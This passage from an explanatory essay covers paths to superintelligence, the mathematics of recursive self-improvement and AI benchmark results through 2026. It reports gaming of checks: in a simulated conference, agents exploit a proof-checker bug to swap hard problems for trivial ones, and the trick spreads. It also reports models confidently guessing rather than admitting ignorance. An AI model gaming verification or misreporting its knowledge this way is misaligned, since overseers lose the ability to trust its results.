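4. Take the first step of the best plan, observe the result and repeat.

LeCun thinks machines should learn, largely from video, to make predictions that leave out irrelevant detail. A person who knocks a glass off a table, for example, can predict that it will break without predicting the path of every splinter. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company based on this approach.

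Genewein and colleagues also discuss world models, along with several less radical changes, including one to how models handle long inputs. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, compares each token with every other, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the computation this step requires. Newer designs such as Mamba process the text in order and update a running summary, so doubling the length only doubles the computation, but the summary may lose information that matters later.

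A deeper problem may be that AI learns mostly from concepts people have already formed. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, calls this the abstraction barrier. He imagines training a modern model on as much text as today's models use, but with only the knowledge people had before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. If that is right, progress might require machines that form new concepts from raw observation and test them by experiment, which would limit their progress to the speed of experiments. The thought experiment is suggestive, but nobody has run it at that scale. It also sets a very high standard, since no single person got from medieval physics to relativity either.

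This path fails if the missing idea does not exist or takes fifty years to find, and trend lines cannot predict either outcome. By late 2026 no rival method had displaced the transformer among leading models, but the way those models were trained had changed considerably. Genewein and colleagues report that practice on artificial tasks has begun to use as much training compute as text prediction, or more. Language models may therefore gain some of what critics said they lacked through gradual additions, without anyone announcing a new method.

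### Large groups of AI agents

Because engineers can copy AI systems, a superintelligence could consist of millions of AGIs, none of them a genius. In Genewein and colleagues' account, the AGIs would divide up a problem, work on all the parts at once and pool what they learned. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to ten thousand people at once, but an AI chief executive more or less could.

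Bostrom's version of this path relied mainly on people. *SRG 4*, another of the reading group's summaries, mentions better communication, better incentives and less bureaucracy as ways to make human organisations more capable. Such improvements could never meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which uses the best that large human groups can do as its baseline, although AI agents could meet it.

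Two conditions have to hold. The first is that the work can be divided into parts that agents can do at the same time. If 1 per cent of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, 10,000 agents finish it only about 99 times faster than one agent, because adding agents doesn't speed up those steps. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If only 0.1 per cent is sequential, the same agents finish about 900 times faster.

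The agents must also make different mistakes. Suppose each agent overlooks a certain kind of error 30 per cent of the time. Ten agents checking independently would all miss it about six times in a million, but ten identical copies with the same blind spot would all miss it 30 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone. Human groups gain much of their strength from specialists who think differently. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of one model can do this when given different instructions.

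In September 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced the blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed in these equations to infinity. The run took about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence involves something like 20,000 experts working for ten years, or 200,000 years of work. The comparison is rough because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but it suggests that the imagined organisation is much larger than OpenAI's run.

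The origin of the main idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run shows that a group of agents can carry out an extremely difficult plan, but it is weaker evidence that they can come up with one.

Mathematics also suits groups of agents unusually well because a computer can check the result, although the checking can go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the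 cheating. A company that set a million agents to work on economic policy would have no proof checker, so it might be slow to notice that they were producing nonsense. Research on how a group's ability grows with its size has only recently begun.

### Whole brain emulation

Emulation would avoid the need to understand intelligence by copying something that already has it. In The Conversation, Bostrom describes the process in roughly these steps:

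1. Preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through microscopes.
2. Use image-recognition software to trace each neuron from slice to slice and reconstruct the map of connections.
3. Add a mathematical model of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

A brain emulation would be about as intelligent as the person whose brain it copied. To become superintelligent, it would need to run faster or in many copies. At a thousand times normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

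The feasibility of brain emulation depends on how much detail it must simulate. If a map of the connections and a simple model of each cell are enough, engineers can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. The physicist Richard Jones, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites, argues that a working emulation would have to simulate individual molecules, which would make the project infeasible. Landgrebe and Smith's objection about measuring 10²⁶ particles applies only if Jones is at least roughly right about the detail required.

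Experiments on small animals give some support to both sides. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of a worm, *C. elegans*, since 1986, but they still cannot predict everything the worm does from its wiring, partly because the map does not give the strength of each connection. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly. They built a very simple simulation from a map of its brain and, although it was far from a working copy of a fly, used it to correctly predict many of the neurons involved in feeding.

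Brain maps are growing quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of the fruit-fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped about 500 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and fills more than a million cubic millimetres. The complete fly map came 38 years after the worm's and has about 460 times as many neurons. At that rate, a complete human map would arrive in about 2107. That estimate relies on only two maps, and scanning has become much faster lately, so Bostrom's rough guess of mid-century for emulation is not absurd, though it looks optimistic.

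Emulation might not arrive first even if it is possible. Bostrom expected that partial success would teach researchers enough to build brain-inspired AI before anyone completed a faithful copy of a brain. In a survey that the reading group summarised, none of those who replied from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers chose emulation as an approach likely to contribute most to human-level AI, while 46 per cent of people at AGI conferences did.

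### Biological enhancement and brain–computer interfaces

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose among embryos. If doctors could predict intelligence from genes, parents could choose the embryo with the highest predicted score. The expected gain is

*σ* × *m*(*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the embryos, and *m*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* tends to be. For two embryos *m* is 0.56, and for a thousand it is 3.24. With *σ* at 7.5 IQ points, the gains are about 4 points and 24 points, which match Bostrom's figures. Five hundred times as many embryos therefore give less than six times the gain.

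Those figures assume far better genetic prediction than anyone had in 2014, when *SRG 4* reported that genetic data explained only 1 or 2 per cent of the differences in intelligence. Prediction has improved since, and some American companies now sell embryo screening that includes intelligence, but the expected gains are still small. Repeating the selection over many generations could achieve much more. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Bostrom thought that genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Researchers have grown working eggs from stem cells in mice, but doing this safely in people is much harder.

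Even if enhancement worked, it would be slow, because a child born in 2027 would not start a research career until about 2050. Enhanced people would also still have the limits of biological brains, and no one person would have time to master every field. Bostrom therefore did not expect enhancement to let people keep up with machines. He thought it would bring superintelligent machines sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

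Brain–computer interfaces could in principle give a person perfect recall and instant arithmetic. Bostrom was doubtful about them, for reasons given in passages from his book that a reader quotes under the forum post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. Surgery risks infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient might accept but a healthy person probably would not. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain would still have to make sense of any data an implant added. To think much faster, a person would need most of the brain replaced, and an engineer who could build the replacement would already have AGI without the surgery.

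Another reader of the post objected that information leaves the brain far more slowly than it enters, so an implant that read thoughts directly might help more. It would probably speed up typing, but if someone spends an hour working out an idea and five minutes writing it down, even an instantaneous link would save only the five minutes. Paralysed patients have used implants to move cursors and produce speech. This benefits them greatly, but it only restores abilities that other people have. A person with an excellent link to a superintelligent computer might be very powerful, but the computer would do most of the thinking.

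### How the paths combine

An argument that superintelligence is impossible has to rule out every path to it, because one working path would be enough. A proof that language models will never get there would not rule out LeCun's world models. The Ingenia theorem, even if it applied to human behaviour, would cover machines that learn from examples of what people do, but not emulations, which copy the brain itself. Lucas's argument would cover emulations on digital computers but not genetically enhanced people, who would count as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, though not under one limited to AI. Landgrebe and Smith attempt an argument broad enough to rule out every kind of machine.

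Proving a limit on intelligence itself would be easier than ruling out each path separately, since such a proof would also cover methods that nobody has thought of. Someone who claims only that nobody will build superintelligence by 2035 has less to prove, and can mostly ignore embryo selection and emulation because both are too slow.

Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from the number of paths, which he thought made eventual success more likely. Suppose that there are four paths, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

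1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent, although each path on its own will probably fail. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected that there are not really many paths and that "they are not independent". This matters a great deal to the answer. Imagine an obstacle that would block all four paths, such as a long collapse in investment or a war that destroyed the main chip factories. Let *s* be the chance that no such obstacle appears. For each path still to have a 20 per cent chance overall, it must have a chance of 0.2/*s* when the way is clear, so the total becomes

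*s* × [1 − (1 − 0.2/*s*)⁴]

| Chance that no shared obstacle appears | Each path's chance if none appears | Chance that at least one path works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the four paths all succeed or all fail together, so they amount to one path. The paths on Google DeepMind's list probably fall somewhere in the middle. All four need large numbers of chips, and Genewein and colleagues identify several obstacles that could affect more than one path, including cost, deliberate regulation and the difficulty of measuring progress once machines surpass the people who test them. Bostrom's older list was more varied. It included embryo selection, for example, which a chip shortage would not prevent. But the paths that differ most from AI are also the slowest.

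The failure of one path could also make another more likely to succeed. If scaling stalled, companies would probably move money and researchers into new methods. In the extreme case where no two paths could both succeed, the four chances add up to 80 per cent. An estimate of 20 per cent for each path is therefore compatible with any total from 20 to 80 per cent. A much firmer sceptic who gives each path only 5 per cent should put the chance of superintelligence at nearly 19 per cent if the paths are independent, and can keep it at 5 per cent only by arguing that whatever stops one path will stop them all.

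## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or stall

Recursive self-improvement could speed up every other path to superintelligence, because AI systems that are better at research would find better algorithms and new methods sooner. A company uses its current model to write code, run experiments and look for improvements, then trains the next model with whatever works. If the next model is a better researcher, or is cheaper to run so the company can afford more copies, the next round starts with more research capacity than the last. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but each round might gain less than the one before.

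### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop use one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The left-hand side is how fast capability *A* increases, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how much that speed depends on the capability already reached. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year. After one year, capability is 2.25 if *r* is 0.5 and 2.72 if *r* is 1. If *r* is 2, capability passes every finite number before the year ends. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to do that, so the result is mainly a sign that something the equation leaves out must limit growth before then.

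When *r* is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms but never stops. With *r* at 0.5, capability after *t* years is (1 + *t*/2)², which reaches 100 at year 18. Progress halts only if the modeller separately assumes a ceiling on capability.

The value of *r* comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because twice as many people working at once partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Now let *A* be the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the exponents combine to give

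*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

The loop accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.7, then *r* is 1.2 when *β* is 0.5 but 0.8 when *β* is 0.9. Some papers, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), instead use the ratio *λ*/*β*, which they call the returns to research. The loop accelerates when that ratio is above 1, which is the same condition.

### Each round takes time

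The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to train and test a model before the model can help build its successor. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such round the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. But if the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit.

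Growth can still be faster than exponential when every round takes the same time. In the last column of this table, *r* is still 2 but there is only one round a year, so each year capability increases by the square of its current level.

| Years | *r* = 0.5, continuous | *r* = 1, continuous | *r* = 2, continuous | *r* = 2, yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite | 2 |
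| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | – | 6 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20.1 | – | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | – | 1,806 |

Ord also describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, speed would never become infinite, but it would eventually rise 4,096-fold a year.

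Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, since better ways of training a model from scratch take months to develop and new chipmaking technology can take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate for a while, settle into a fast exponential and then level off. This makes a mathematical explosion less likely, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because even if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's progress.

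His result also means that early measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless the shape of the curve is already known, because the loop may strengthen or weaken later.

### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

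Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Lasting acceleration with a fixed supply of chips and human staff requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster, but the project still waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

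Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and both figures must exceed 1. AI became roughly 2.5 times more efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli uses estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before, and arrives at returns of 3.45.

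The capability figure is less reliable than the efficiency figure in one respect, because it assumes that the 96 METR tasks behind it resemble AI research as a whole. Tasks with a clear endpoint may leave out the parts of research that are hardest to automate, such as deciding what to study. Both ranges are also wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but that share depends on input ranges chosen to span the published estimates, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency seems the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

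### Whether compute would hold research back

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers. These researchers would also need compute for experiments, and without it, even a million brilliant ones might achieve little.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute and researchers start out equally important, and a company acquires a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more compute for experiments. If the elasticity is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, its research effort slightly less than doubles, and even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it. An elasticity below 1 would therefore prevent AI's self-improvement from accelerating through better software alone, unless new ideas became easier to find as research advanced.

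In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. This is the percentage by which companies increase the compute they use per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. They used 27 observations of the choices made by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

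Their two methods gave opposite answers. When they measured compute in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and compute could easily replace each other. The elasticity was −0.10 when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

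The methods disagree because models grew while compute became cheaper. Companies responded to the lower price by using far more compute per researcher, which looks like replacing researchers with compute. But an experiment on a model of the latest size needed so much more compute that the cost of running one rose faster than wages. If researchers need experiments of that size, companies were buying the extra compute just to keep running them.

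The data are not good enough to show which method is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second method, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first method's result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and a different calculation reduced it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

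Better theory could ease the bottleneck. If AI researchers became steadily better at using small experiments to predict how large models would behave, they would need fewer large experiments.

### The case for a stall

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) that an intelligence explosion would require intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given strong enough evidence that it would. Rapid growth often ends early. For example, a model from 1960 fitted the accelerating rise in world population well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

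Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell 18-fold, so the industry needed far more research to maintain that rate.

This is a good reason to include *β* in the equation, but it doesn't show that *β* is larger than *λ*. If chips doubled in power every two years over that period, they improved about three-million-fold, while the research needed to sustain the pace rose only 18-fold. Since 3,000,000^0.194 is about 18, *β* was roughly a fifth of *λ*, and the returns to research were about 5. If each improvement in chips had also supplied a matching increase in researchers, progress would have accelerated. But chipmaking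 also needs factories and money, and returns may be lower for AI software. The central estimates that Tadepalli collected run from about 0.8 to 4. Such figures establish neither a stall nor, as Thorstad rightly says, a long acceleration.

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, by November 2025, nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that experiments designed to produce it had yielded modest gains for one or two rounds before levelling off. El Louadi adds that progress was getting more expensive. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The exam scores are poor evidence of a stall, because gains have to shrink as models approach 100 per cent. The lack of sustained self-improvement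 is better evidence, though the record ends in 2025.

### How much AI research AI does now

AI does much more of the work than it did when El Louadi wrote. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. Its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but there is also some evidence about AI's judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

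But people still direct the process. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that nearly all studied limited improvement against a fixed standard, usually with a person checking the results. Choosing research directions and judging the results remained the main obstacles. Published papers may lag behind companies' private work, but better models alone don't prove that there is a self-reinforcing loop. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing improvements.

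Cunningham and colleagues directly estimate the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On their assumptions, the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and its staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15 per cent a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

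Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be about 2 to 4 per cent a point. But the threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, and the paper cites one estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate were used and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a true fourfold gain would be enough to reach it. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the loop was strengthening. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

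The evidence supports a narrower version of El Louadi's finding. It does not show a self-sustaining loop, but AI now contributes substantially to building its successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because the loop would still slow if its returns to research were below 1.

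Acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose that AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the compute in training. Reducing that process's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but the gains would then stop until AI could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI might improve rapidly at tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as making code run faster, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. A system like that could be superhuman at AI research without being superintelligent.

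### Stalling below or above the human level

The exponent *r* affects how fast capability rises, while a ceiling determines how high it can go. Capability could rise quickly with a high *r* but stop just short of human ability, or rise slowly with a low *r* but pass human ability and keep going. Thorstad's argument is mainly about speed, so someone could accept all of it and still expect superintelligence eventually.

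If AI stalled below the human level, people would still have to do the parts of AI research that machines could not. This might happen because the training data lacked something essential, or because nobody found a way to check the machines' judgement. Recursive self-improvement could not lead to superintelligence while the obstacle lasted, but human researchers could use more compute and new methods to try to remove it.

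If AI's self-improvement stalled well above the human level, AI could become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense without an endless intelligence explosion, though it might never meet Google DeepMind's higher standard. Ord lists several possible limits at that level, including those of silicon chips and neural networks. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a weak version of the singularity hypothesis on similar grounds, arguing that it is almost as worrying for safety as the strong version and much easier to support.

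If progress doesn't stall until AI is far above the human level, governments might have very little time to respond. This is one reason to consider rules that take effect when AI research is automated. Companies could also slow the cycle of AI improving AI by giving their AI researchers other work, such as safety research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates how much they would have to divert. Under its central estimates, runaway growth slows to exponential growth if the diverted share rises to 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. Exponential growth could still be too fast for anyone to supervise.

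## What AI progress and expert forecasts say about feasibility

Estimates of how fast AI could improve itself depend on guesses about what happens inside a few companies, but what AI systems can already do is easier to observe. In 2026 they went from failing at simple puzzle games to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. How much this reveals about superintelligence depends on what kind of ability each result required and whether the systems had seen the answers in advance.

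### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) made up of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out what the squares represent, what each move does and how to win. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

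The score rewards efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026), a paper about one system for playing the games, gives the formula. For each level it completes, an AI earns

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline, the median number among people who finished that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns only a quarter of the credit. Later levels also carry more weight, with level six counting six times as much as level one. An AI that gets through only the first three of six levels can therefore score at most 6/21, or 29 per cent.

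*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the verified scores up to July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest ones.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
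| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the adapted setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. Neither setup reveals a game's rules. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapted score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should not need the extra help.

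With that help, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. So a machine can now learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from less experience than a typical person needs.

That is still a long way from superintelligence. The baseline comes from members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. Scores stop at 100 per cent, so the test cannot tell apart a machine that is slightly better than people and one that is vastly better. The games also have fixed rules and goals. Neither ARC Prize nor Gary Marcus calls GPT-6 Astra an AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

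### From set problems to an open one

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the two scores do not come from exactly the same test, but a revision could hardly explain a gap of more than 90 points. The result shows a command of advanced mathematics that few people have, though the problems were ones that somebody had already solved.

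Nobody had answered the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula, Li(*x*), estimates how many there are up to *x*. If π(*x*) is the true number, the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that

|π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| ≤ *C* √*x* ln *x*

for some constant *C* and every *x* from 2 upwards. Up to 10²⁰, for example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is wrong by less than one part in a hundred million.

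On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the release and also passed an outside mathematician's checks.

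Proving the Riemann Hypothesis took a different kind of ability from doing well on a benchmark, because mathematicians had been trying for 167 years and nobody knew which approach would work. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof therefore shows what an expert and Claude can do together, but leaves some doubt about how far Claude would have got alone.

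Mathematics is also only one field, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to breadth because it covers many kinds of task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), up from the 169 that GPT-6 Astra had scored about two months earlier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or two to three points every two months. One release is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The index shows that models are improving at many kinds of task at once, but no score on it is defined as superintelligence, so it doesn't show how far they still have to go.

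### When a high score means little

Landgrebe and Smith say that benchmarks have given a false impression of progress. They say some tests mark correct answers wrong, and others are contaminated, meaning the models trained on text that included the answers.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. For each task, the model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

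That percentage applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which were ones that models tended to fail. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. These faulty tasks also make models look less capable than they are. If nobody could solve them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent, and the best model at the time had already reached 80.9.

Contamination has the opposite effect and inflates scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Google and Anthropic could recite details of some tasks or their solutions.

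Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with those on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination, where leading models at first scored only about 23 per cent. They accept that harder tasks explain part of the gap. That gap has since closed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

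But the same audit supports their general complaint, because OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken too. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. In roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks, a correct solution could fail. A model that scores 80 per cent must have passed some of those, whether by luck, by correctly guessing what the tests required, or from memory.

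Public votes also have problems. On Chatbot Arena, people pick which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. AI models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. All of these are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

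This criticism is strongest against tests whose questions are public. It has less force against ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize keeps most of the games hidden, so models cannot memorise them. Developers can still practise on the 25 public games and build thousands of similar ones, so the hidden games may be more familiar than they look. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent using an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access or training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate engineering choices, which suggests that such scores partly reflect how much work people have put into one kind of test.

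Claude could not have memorised the Riemann proof from its training data, because no proof existed. A plausible but invalid argument would not have passed the check either, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Mathematics has fixed rules, which may limit what the proof implies for other fields, but that is no reason to doubt the achievement.

### Guessing and judging research

The leading models still have weaknesses that would be strange in a superintelligence, such as often guessing when they do not know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If that model got 60 questions in 100 right, it would give wrong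 answers to about 24 and admit ignorance on about 16.

Guessing does not look like a fixed limit of the technology, however. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often, so a low rate does not prove wide knowledge, but it does show that developers can train models to guess less.

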